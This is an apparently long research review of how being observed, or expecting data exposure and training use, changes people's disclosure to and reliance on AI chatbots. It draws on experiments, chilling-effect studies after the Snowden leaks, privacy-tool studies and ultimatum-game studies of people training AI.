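Gratch and colleagues cite an older survey technique in which respondents write their answers on a sheet and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually open the envelope. By that logic, a contractor who might read a chat next month should inhibit a chatbot user less than a colleague listening live next door would.

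### Being seen to take an AI's advice

Observation can also change how people use an AI system's answers. For *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant tried to identify 50 blurred pictures, choosing from 16 options such as a bear, a bicycle or an oven. An AI system then gave its answer, and if it disagreed, the participant could switch. Almog told everyone, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

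Participants received $7, plus another $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct, so they had a financial reason to take good advice. At the end, everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two to find out whether they had won the bonus. Half of them, chosen at random, were told beforehand that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. Both groups expected to face a stranger on video, so they differed only in whether they expected this review.

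People who expected the review used the AI's recommendation less often than the other group, which used it in 44% of rounds. The difference was 4.5 percentage points. In rounds where the AI disagreed with them, the drop was 6.9 points, from 79%. Their final accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%.

Participants who expected a review turned down more advice, but they don't seem to have been trying harder on their own. Before seeing the advice, they were about as accurate as the other participants and took about as long to answer. Almog calculates that when the prospect of a review changed their decision, they gave up advice that was right 85% of the time for answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time.

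With 110 people in each group, the estimates are rough. The standard error on the 4.5-point drop is 2.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from half a point to nearly nine. However, the questionnaire answers differed in the same direction. Before the call, 42 people in the review group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 in the other group. In the review group, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group.

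Almog also found that the drop in AI use was 9.6 points larger among non-white participants than among white participants, who showed no response. The comparison was exploratory and included fewer than 90 non-white participants, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, observation would distort the records of some groups much more than others, even if everyone were equally aware of being observed.

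Almog considered demand effects. Participants may have responded partly because they wanted to look good to an authority figure. Almog was studying this kind of pressure, which a manager might also exert, so it is not a flaw in the design. It would be a bigger problem if participants worked out what the study was about and behaved accordingly. To make this less likely, Almog showed each person only one version of the instructions, worded them neutrally and followed a script on the calls. Some participants may still have taken the review as a hint that they should rely on the AI less.

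A follow-up makes that explanation less likely. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 freelancers on the job site Upwork under the company name BuildingAI, and debriefed them afterwards. The freelancers did a similar task for $10, and a human resources specialist would help decide who got further work at double the pay. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when they knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when they knew the specialist would also see how often they switched. Accuracy again fell by 2.7 points, from 79.1% to 76.4%.

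Almog had told these workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good record didn't help either. Their worry may have been realistic, because when Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate one another, they rated people lower for using AI. Accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

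In both experiments, people accepted less advice when they were observed, although the advice was no worse. A developer who treats acceptance as a sign of quality would have concluded that the AI's answers were more useful to the unobserved group. However, the participants were sorting pictures and did not have to reveal anything about their health.

### Admitting to AI use, and posting under observation

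If people are embarrassed about relying on AI, surveys may undercount how many do. Estimates of AI use from different surveys of the same setting vary by as much as 40 percentage points. Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. Asking about peers lets people describe common behaviour without confessing to it. The rate students reported for themselves was about 30 percentage points lower than the rate they reported for their peers.

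The researchers think shame explains the gap, but KQED notes that students might be under-reporting their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. A student who constantly hears about classmates cheating with ChatGPT could sincerely believe that nearly all of them use it.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment, which doesn't depend on guesses about other people. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many apply to them, without saying which. Others see the same list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement describes, and no individual has to admit to anything. The Vietnamese undergraduates in the study concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. Bursztyn and colleagues warn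 that such lists can confuse people or make the topic seem more sensitive, but the result supports the idea that at least some students hide their AI use.

At work, people may exaggerate their AI use instead of hiding it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that employees might do this if their bosses want them to use AI, and Imas agrees that context matters. A developer's logs avoid this misreporting because they record use whether or not the user would admit to it.

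Evidence about what people write under observation comes from social media. Saha describes a study in which he and his colleagues monitored the accounts of participants who knew the researchers were studying their posts. Some participants posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. Saha expects something similar from chatbot users who come to believe that companies record and reuse their conversations. That's a reasonable guess, but people who post on social media already write for an audience and are used to worrying about it. Some participants may also have tried to look like good research subjects.

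### What makes the effect larger, and whether it fades

How people present themselves depends heavily on the topic. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis finding that people disclose more to a computer, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. But a topic can be sensitive in one setting and harmless in another. Almog's participants minded being seen to need help with a blurred picture of an oven, though the picture itself was not embarrassing. The driver may be comfortable asking an AI system to write his emails until he thinks his employer can see him doing it.

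A human audience also seems to make the effect larger. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, pooled nine studies and found that 15% of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour. They quote 42% for human observers, but that figure comes from studies that measured behaviour such as hand washing, so the comparison is very loose. People may not notice changes in their own behaviour, and Herath and colleagues rate all the camera studies as at high risk of bias.

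The reader who most inhibits a chatbot user may be someone they know, such as a flatmate or sister, rather than a reviewer at OpenAI. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea about sharing accounts for AI systems, mostly ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. People who share an account can often open each other's conversations, and the study found that users adjusted their behaviour because of this. The researchers began recruiting among their own contacts, so the study can't show how common such adjustments are.

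Being identifiable should matter too, since nobody can punish or think less of a person they can't identify. But a promise of anonymity may not reassure people. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans, so a cautious respondent has some reason to doubt the promise. Observation can also affect people when their names aren't attached. Gratch and colleagues told both groups that the interview preserved their anonymity, and the specialist in Almog's Upwork experiment saw only anonymised profiles.

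Anonymity may also make little difference when people have little to hide. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), a four-month study of remote meetings, found that telling participants their ratings would be anonymous did not change the ratings. By analogy, worries about who will see a response may have little effect on whether someone gives a recipe a thumbs-up, but more effect on how they describe their drinking.

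Some effects of being watched fade quickly. In one study in McCambridge and colleagues' review, patients reported 13% better care when researchers sat in on their consultations, but the clinicians were back to normal after 10 to 15 patients. Six studies in Herath and colleagues' review also suggest that people relax the longer they spend in front of a camera. For *How we browse* (2021), researchers recorded people's web browsing for two weeks and compared the first week with the second, expecting any self-consciousness to wear off. They saw no clear sign of this in the amount of browsing, and only 2 of 31 participants said they had changed what they did. This comparison would miss anyone who stayed careful for both weeks, or who browsed just as much but avoided certain sites.

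The effect on Almog's 220 participants was steady across all 50 rounds, with no sign that they were getting used to the idea. But the task took only about half an hour, and the call was still ahead of them. Gratch and colleagues mention a study that followed patients for longer, in which the result depended on what they were talking to. Patients who dealt repeatedly with a virtual human described themselves more and more flatteringly, while those who used a text-based system became more frank.

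## What people leave out when exposure seems likely

Most of the people in those experiments had to answer the questions they were asked, but a chatbot user can leave out a detail or not ask at all. Researchers can study missing details by comparing what a person typed with the information that person had. Missing questions are harder to study, because researchers need to know how often people asked before they had a reason to stop. Some of the best-known evidence comes from an encyclopedia and a search engine.

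### Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the programmes the documents revealed, PRISM, collected emails, chat logs and other data from large internet companies. Millions of people learned at roughly the same time that a government might be watching what they did online, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

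Penney (2016) made this comparison for English Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects*. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so avoiding an article for fear of surveillance would be a clear chilling effect. To find articles that might worry readers, he matched articles to 48 of the terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Some of these, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", sound risky to look up, but others, such as "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment", would worry hardly anyone.

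He also asked 415 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, to rate the topics from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about a topic. They gave an average of 2.62, still below the midpoint, for how likely they were to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The answers varied by topic, from 3.46 for improvised explosive devices to 2.07 for Nigeria.

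The 48 articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. A simple average can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before an event and another after it. In words, the model is:

*monthly views = starting level + (trend × month) + jump in June 2013 + (change in trend × months since June 2013)*

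The jump captures a sudden drop. The change in trend shows whether views then recovered or kept falling.

For all 48 articles, the model gave a sudden drop of about 995,000 views, a third of the total for May, and no statistically significant change in trend. But the page on Hamas distorted these figures. It normally had about 72,000 views a month, but had more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Without that page, the sudden drop was just under 25%, and the trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

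Removing the Hamas page is reasonable because the wars explain both spikes. But much of the evidence for a lasting chill depends on removing it. With the page included, the change in trend could easily have been chance (p = 0.19).

### How much of the drop was due to surveillance

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell suddenly in June 2013, by about 15%, so Penney treats about 10 of the 25 percentage points as needing explanation. He also compared the 30 articles that his raters considered most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects. He reran some of the models to correct for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other.

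| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | −26% | −25% |
| 23 articles on domestic security, mostly agencies | −19% | −7% |
| 34 articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and power cuts | −2% | Not given |
| 26 of the most popular articles | No significant change | Not given |

The security articles are the most awkward comparison. Penney describes their 19% drop as not statistically significant, but the p-value in his appendix is 0.01, which would normally count as significant. The corrected figure of 7% could be due to chance.

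The drop specific to sensitive articles could be anywhere from 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Every comparison shows a drop, so some readers probably did avoid these pages, but the estimates vary too widely to show precisely how many.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also explain part of the drop. If it led people to read about terrorism on Wikipedia, views would have fallen as interest faded, even without Snowden's leaks. The infrastructure and popular articles wouldn't show this decline.

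The data also count page views rather than people, and they don't show where readers live or whether they found the same information elsewhere. Penney acknowledges these limits. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book, he says his findings led the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers to ask him to be an expert witness in its lawsuit against the NSA. He served unpaid because he believed in the rights at stake.

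### Google searches, and how long the effect lasted

Penney built on a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who used Google Trends to track searches in 41 countries before and after the same revelations. They compared sensitive and embarrassing search terms with neutral ones. Penney reports that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

After news of NSA surveillance, searches fell for personally sensitive terms as well as for terms that might interest a government, according to a summary in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* by Festic, Büchi and colleagues. The personal terms are closer to what people ask chatbots. The NSA presumably has no interest in health concerns like the van driver's trembling hand, but the news may have made people more cautious about embarrassing subjects in general. If so, a court case about fraud could also make people more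 cautious about asking health questions.

Penney lists several weaknesses in the Google study. It covered too short a period to show a lasting effect. Google Trends supplies adjusted figures on a scale from 0 to 100, so the number of searches that disappeared can't be calculated. The study had no true control group, because the surveillance could have affected anyone. People may also have typed the same words into another search engine.

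Some evidence supports that last possibility. Festic and colleagues cite research by Rosso and others, who found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, increased from June 2013. A person who moves to DuckDuckGo has not given up a lawful enquiry, so this would weaken the case for a chilling effect. But it would make little difference to Google's records, which lack the search whether the person abandons it or makes it elsewhere. Likewise, a chatbot developer loses the driver's question if he keeps it to himself or takes it to a competitor.

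Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasted. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor from May 2013 to January 2014. Penney quotes his conclusion that the changes "faded quickly". But views of the terrorism articles were still declining after 14 months. Both findings could be right, because Preibusch studied steps people take to protect themselves. Someone might lose interest in Tor after a few weeks but still prefer not to look up car bombs. Neither dataset extends beyond August 2014.

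### A newer experiment with small reminders

After an event like the Snowden leaks, everyone hears the news at once, so it is hard to know what people would have done without it. Festic and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who would be reminded of surveillance, and when. In autumn 2023, they sent 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland a notification and a short news article every three days for six weeks, 19 times in total. They told participants the study was about online news.

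Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. For example, one ordinary article covered new abortion bans in US states, while the surveillance version was about women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone would use the data against them.

Participants then said how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked them to search for information about the topic and paste in a link, unless they felt uncomfortable doing so. Some topics included a personal question, such as whether participants had been vaccinated against COVID, which they could decline to answer.

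The same person was 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion, on a five-point scale, when they received a surveillance version. The odds of completing the search fell by 13%, and the odds of answering the personal question fell by 23%. An 80% chance of doing each would fall to about 78% for the search and 75% for the question.

These effects are small, but the reminders were weak. On a five-point scale of how closely people felt watched online, participants averaged 3.77 after a surveillance version and 3.69 after an ordinary one. Because they felt watched even after the ordinary version, the experiment can't show how they would behave if they felt unobserved.

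In focus groups with 33 of the participants, some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues estimate that the effect on sharing opinions plausibly ranged from a fall of half a point for some people to a rise of 0.17 points for others. They suggest that some people may react to a threat to their freedom by asserting that freedom.

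The effect showed little sign of building up over time. People who happened to receive more surveillance versions were somewhat less comfortable searching, but not detectably less willing to share opinions or personal information. This was a weak test, because most participants received about the same number.

People report much larger changes when researchers ask them directly. After news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from Facebook profiles, 42% of more than 2,200 American social media users said they had changed how they behaved on Facebook, and 25% said they censored their posts, according to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*. Some surely did, but people may overstate such changes after a scandal, when caution sounds like the sensible answer.

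### Details that people take out of a message

None of this research involved chatbots. Chatbot studies have mostly looked at details people remove from a conversation, often with the help of software.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a copy of the ChatGPT interface to summarise and sort emails, search long contracts and draft messages. The researchers supplied the documents, planted sensitive details in them and encouraged the students to treat the material as real or as their own.

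In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive details. One left out the sender and recipient lines of some emails, but gave this up in later tasks. The tenth hardly used the chatbot.

For the second session, one to four days later, the researchers added a privacy panel. It appeared when a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, street address, date of birth or US Social Security number. The student could replace the detail with a label, swap it for a fake one, make some kinds of detail less precise, or send it unchanged. Three students anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Four students also began removing details by hand before pressing send.

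They had practical reasons for their choices. Several replaced Social Security numbers with labels because the chatbot didn't need the numbers. One student used fake email addresses to still show that people were writing to each other, but the panel gave every address the same fake value, so the correspondents were impossible to tell apart. Another reduced street addresses to a state and postcode so that the chatbot could still estimate travel times.

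By design, the panel ignored some sensitive material, such as health and financial details. Only one student looked for details the panel had missed. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be more, but did nothing about them. Such a tool may therefore change which details reach a dataset, depending on what it was designed to recognise.

One student stopped anonymising his messages after he switched off training and the chatbot's memory. He reasoned that the company had promised not to train on them and would "lose a lot of money" if it did.

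There were only ten students, so these numbers show what people may do, not how common it is. The panel also always came second, and it both reminded people about privacy and made anonymising easy. One student said he wouldn't normally bother.

The lack of concern in the first session is more striking. A companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), appears to describe the same ten students. At least a week before that session, they had answered a survey asking how important it was to protect sensitive information when using chatbots. They were also sharing their screens with a researcher. Even so, most of them did not think about privacy while they worked.

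### Editing a conversation afterwards

In a larger experiment, reported in *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, including any use they had hidden. At the end, 66 participants submitted the conversation as it stood, and 62 could edit it freely first. The other 60 could edit it with help from an AI system, which highlighted identifying details and offered to replace them with a label or vaguer wording.

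The group with AI help removed 41.2% of the identifying details, including names, dates, employers, places and health information. People who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more identifying details than they started with. Most of their edits corrected typing errors, changed answers or added explanations, and some additions included new personal details.

In the group with help, 71% of participants reduced the amount of identifying information, compared with 23% in the free-editing group, although all of them could have deleted the same things. People may not notice what identifies them when they reread their own words, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were indifferent to privacy.

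Participants who had revealed the most identifying details still had the most exposed after removing some. The quarter with the most details started with an average of 13.3 and removed 36% of them, while the quarter with the fewest started with 3.5 and removed 62%.

Li and colleagues found no significant loss in the quality of the answers, which an AI model scored for relevance, clarity and detail. This is encouraging for developers, since a conversation about a job interview is about as useful with "a school district" in place of the district's name. But the suggestions covered identifying details, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have let the software delete an embarrassing admission.

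It is also unclear whom the participants wanted to hide information from. After editing, all of them agreed to give the researchers the original version too, so some may have followed the software's suggestions without being worried about what the researchers would see.

Both studies mostly tested details that were easy to leave out. A chatbot doesn't need a sensitive detail like a Social Security number to find a clause in a contract. The driver's drinking is also sensitive, but it may be the most useful thing he could mention. The students tended to share whatever they thought the chatbot needed, which suggests that he would include it. However, he may act differently because he would be writing about himself, while the students used documents from a researcher.

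### Conversations that a chatbot says it will forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether people were more open about themselves when they expected the chatbot to forget. They recruited 127 Americans for two short chats about a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies and tastes.

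The chatbot introduced itself to 63 participants as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the other 64 as a companion that would remember everything and get to know them. In the second session, the companion displayed the first conversation above the new one.

Participants who discussed loneliness in the first session felt more comfortable with the stranger, rating it 5.9 out of 7 on average against 5.2 for the companion. There was no significant difference if they had already chatted about books and music the day before. People who began with hobbies were keener to keep talking to the companion than to the stranger.

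Greater comfort did not clearly lead to greater openness. Participants wrote an average of 86 words about loneliness to the stranger and 73 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated their own honesty almost equally in both conditions, at around 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for higher ratings. Some described holding back from the companion. One kept answers about personal relationships vague, and another avoided names and other identifying details.

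The two chatbots differed in personality as well as memory, so the study can't separate the effect of a lasting record from that of an overfriendly chatbot. The promise to forget was also only partly true. Cox and colleagues stored what participants wrote in both conditions, to fix technical faults and count words, though they did not read it.

Commercial services offer something similar in their temporary chats. If people do write more freely there, their least guarded conversations will be in the mode that the developer has promised not to train on.

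### Why so much personal information still appears

People disclose so much in real chats that a reader might doubt they withhold much at all. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An AI classifier found personal information in 34.5% of the 1,242,109 messages the users had written. Half of the users had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

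The researchers paid the donors and obtained their consent, so very private people are probably missing from the sample. But the donated histories go back to when the donors opened their accounts, and they presumably wrote most of those messages without expecting a researcher to read them. This makes the histories better evidence of ordinary behaviour than a laboratory chat.

"Trust No Bot", a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues that Zaman and Garimella cite, also documented widespread disclosure in real ChatGPT conversations. It found that standard tools for detecting personal information miss much of the context that people reveal.

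This seems hard to reconcile with the survey by Tran and colleagues, in which most ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive. Researchers call this mismatch between stated concern and behaviour the "privacy paradox". One common explanation from behavioural economists, Penney notes, is that people make privacy decisions with limited information and limited ability to work out the consequences.

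The students with the privacy panel suggest a simpler explanation. They weren't thinking about privacy until something reminded them of it, and then most of them acted on it. Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found a similar pattern in experiments where privacy cues reduced what people disclosed. If people act on privacy concerns only when reminded of them, someone can sincerely say in a survey that chats are sensitive and paste a tenancy agreement into one the same afternoon.

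People also get something in return for disclosing. The driver may dislike the idea of a reviewer reading his message and still decide that an answer is worth it.

People can also disclose a lot overall while withholding a great deal on a few subjects. Suppose that 34,500 of every 100,000 messages would contain personal information if nobody felt observed, and that 1,000 of those would concern the user's own legal trouble. If people decide not to send 40% of the messages about legal trouble, the log loses 400 messages. The share of messages containing personal information falls only from 34.5% to about 34.2%, even though 40% of the ones about legal trouble are missing.

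Penney's ratings suggest that avoidance varies by topic, since the same people were much more inclined to avoid reading about explosives than about Nigeria. A developer who checks only whether users still share personal information could miss this avoidance completely.

Readers of an ordinary chat log also can't tell what a user left out, because they have no fuller version to compare it with. If the driver asks only what makes hands tremble, his message looks the same as one from a medical student. The panel study could count omissions because the researchers had planted the details themselves, and Li and colleagues had the conversations from before and after editing.

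A developer who used an AI model to infer what users left out would fill the gaps in the dataset with the model's assumptions. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described themselves and asked a model to guess their demographic traits from the rest. It did well on nationality and fairly well on gender, but its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified half of the women as men, partly because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and it correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Inference also cannot recover conversations that never took place.

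### A before-and-after study of chatbots

The most direct test of whether court cases silence chatbot users would be a before-and-after comparison like Penney's study of Wikipedia. In their summary of key research on chilling effects, Festic and colleagues list five studies of this kind, none of them about chatbots. Three concern the Snowden revelations and two concern new laws.

The two studies of laws found little evidence of self-censorship on Facebook, which is a reason not to assume that people leave things out when exposure seems likely. After Germany introduced a law against hate speech on social media, researchers examined over seven million comments on ten Facebook pages. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but they found no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law found no direct effect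 on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear was associated with greater care about privacy and more political activity.

For chatbots, the May 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve deleted conversations would be a good event to study. It applied to ChatGPT but not to Claude or Gemini, so those services could serve as a comparison. Some Claude and Gemini users would have heard the news and become cautious too, which would make any effect look smaller than it was. The *Heppner* ruling is harder to use because word of it spread gradually, so there would be no single date on which to expect a sudden change. Researchers could still compare American users with English speakers elsewhere.

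Either way, the researchers should choose the topics before looking at the data and have outsiders rate how risky each one seems. For *Heppner*, they might compare questions about the user's own legal position with general questions about how courts work. They would have to set aside questions about the case itself, since news of a ruling makes people curious as well as cautious. Otherwise, a burst of questions about whether chats are private could hide a fall in requests for help with criminal charges.

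To measure what people leave out, researchers would need to count how many people ask about a topic separately from how much detail they give. If fewer people ask about their own legal trouble, some may have stopped asking or gone elsewhere. If the number holds steady but more people write about "a friend" or leave out dates and amounts, they are asking more carefully. Researchers would also have to use the same version of the classifier that sorts the conversations for the whole period, because an update could itself cause a jump in the counts. A new model released in the same month could also cause a jump by attracting different users.

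Developers already have the necessary records. Outsiders could use donated chat histories, which would let them compare each person with their own earlier behaviour. Zaman and Garimella collected such histories in February 2026, so many should cover the months before and after the OpenAI order. But the donors live in four countries where an order from a New York court may have got little attention, and a thousand people may not ask enough legal questions to show a modest change. A more basic problem is that anyone frightened enough to stop confiding in a chatbot is unlikely to give a researcher their entire chat history.

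## How people behave when they know they are teaching the system

Few people in the UK survey by Malki and colleagues were worried about companies training on their chats. Some users may even see it as a chance to teach the system. The van driver gave this kind of strategic feedback when he rated a useful answer thumbs-down, hoping the next version would send people to a doctor sooner.

In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from conversations there. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) cite Tay as a sign that people change their behaviour when they can train an AI. They then tested whether ordinary participants would do so even if it meant giving up a reward.

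### The ultimatum game

They used the ultimatum game, a standard way to study fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both players get the proposed amounts; otherwise, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

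The researchers analysed data from 213 people recruited online. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split in each round. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair.

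The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01), but the groups treated fair offers alike. Judging by the test statistic, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation. Whether an offer came from the AI or a person made no detectable difference.

Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. Their bonus was 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round and nothing otherwise. The rate would rise to 15% in the follow-up session, so they also had a selfish reason to teach the AI to be generous.

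A second experiment, with 339 recruits, tested that explanation. One group expected to meet the AI they trained, another learned that only other participants would meet it, and a control group again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, this time by more than half a standard deviation, with no detectable difference between them. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, the results were very similar when participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

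Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they gain nothing from it. They also suggest that participants may instead have hoped others would return the favour by training a fair AI for them, or may have acted on principle only because it cost them little. The researchers never told participants how the AI would learn, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

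### The webcam icon

The training groups, unlike the control groups, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with the words "Offer used to train AI". The researchers meant this as a reminder about training, but a webcam also suggests that someone is watching. Some participants may have turned down low offers to look principled, which would be the kind of self-presentation that Almog found when people expected a review.

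The second experiment can't show whether the picture alone caused the extra rejections, because both training groups saw the webcam. The two groups behaved alike, as they would have if the picture alone were the cause. But the control groups also knew that they were in a study and that researchers would see their choices, so the webcam may have reminded people of an observer they already knew about.

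Researchers could separate the two motives by showing the webcam to some people whose choices don't train an AI and leaving it out for some people whose choices do. This comparison is not among the main findings of the team's three later papers, although they narrow the possibilities.

In all five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people changed their behaviour to train the AI to be fair. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their new behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit. The habit could have come from wanting to teach the AI or from feeling watched, so its persistence doesn't show which motive people had. It does suggest that chatbot users who switch off training may keep behaving like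 teachers for a while. Their later chats would then be a poor guide to how they would have behaved if they had never known about training.

Kool had told TRIADS that participants in the first experiment thought about the consequences and gave up a little money to gain more later. He is less sure in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, where he says they may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The team hadn't asked participants about their motives.

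In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) gave the AI the opposite role. It would learn to respond to offers, and in a follow-up session either the participants who had trained it or other people would make offers to it. A participant who planned to profit from the follow-up session should have accepted low offers, which would earn money immediately and teach the AI to accept little. If the AI learned to accept $1, its trainer could later keep $9. In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers instead.

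The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI. The result is good evidence that participants were not following a selfish plan. But a participant might have wanted an AI that stands up to unfair treatment, or might have been more embarrassed to accept a bad deal while a webcam was on the screen.

The newest study comes closest to separating a wish to teach from awareness of being recorded. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to allow AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to training, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one.

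People who skipped the explanation of AI training still knew that an AI would learn from them, but knowing this was apparently not enough to change their choices. This favours the teaching hypothesis. However, participants chose whether to read the explanation, and those who read it may also be more bothered by unfairness. To rule this out, researchers would have to decide at random who reads it.

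If chatbot users behave similarly, most will click through a notice about training and carry on as before, while a minority will read it and adjust what they do. The resulting dataset will contain a mix of both kinds of behavior.

### Steering a music player

People also teach systems about their tastes. Research summarised in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that TikTok users followed accounts and shared videos partly to influence what the app showed them. Some also hoped to change what others saw, because they thought TikTok was suppressing content about marginalised groups. They relied on "folk theories", their own ideas about how the algorithm works.

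Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe this behaviour with a simple model. A platform shows a user an item *z*, such as a song, and the user responds with some behaviour *b*, such as skipping it or clicking "like". The user's enjoyment is *U*(*z*, *b*). A naive user thinks only about the current item:

*choose b to maximise U(z, b)*

A strategic user thinks about all *n* items to come, and chooses a rule for responding to them:

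*choose a rule for b to maximise the expected value of U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(zₙ, bₙ)*

A strategic user considers how their response to the first song affects which songs come next. Their behavior depends on how they believe the algorithm works, even if that belief is wrong. If there is only one song, they behave the same as a user who doesn't think ahead.

Suppose someone would enjoy a cat video, worth 1 point to him, but believes that watching it will fill his next nine recommendations with cat videos worth half a point each. If he skips it, he expects nine varied videos worth 1 point each. A naive user watches the video and gets 5.5 points in total, while a strategic user skips it and gets 9. The platform then wrongly records that the strategic user doesn't like cat videos.

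The model yields two testable predictions. Naive users will behave the same whatever they believe about the algorithm and whether or not they expect recommendations later. Strategic users may change their behaviour in response to either.

Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. After excluding people for technical problems, inattention and extreme behaviour, they analysed data from the remaining 657. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a third of participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. The player chose all the songs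 in both sessions at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from better or worse recommendations.

Participants who were told that likes mattered clicked the like and dislike buttons an average of 11.7 times, compared with 6.4 times for those told that listening time mattered. That is a ratio of 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The listening-time group, who were told nothing about the buttons, also clicked less than people who received no information. They seem to have assumed that music services normally learn from likes, and to have clicked less because they thought this one didn't.

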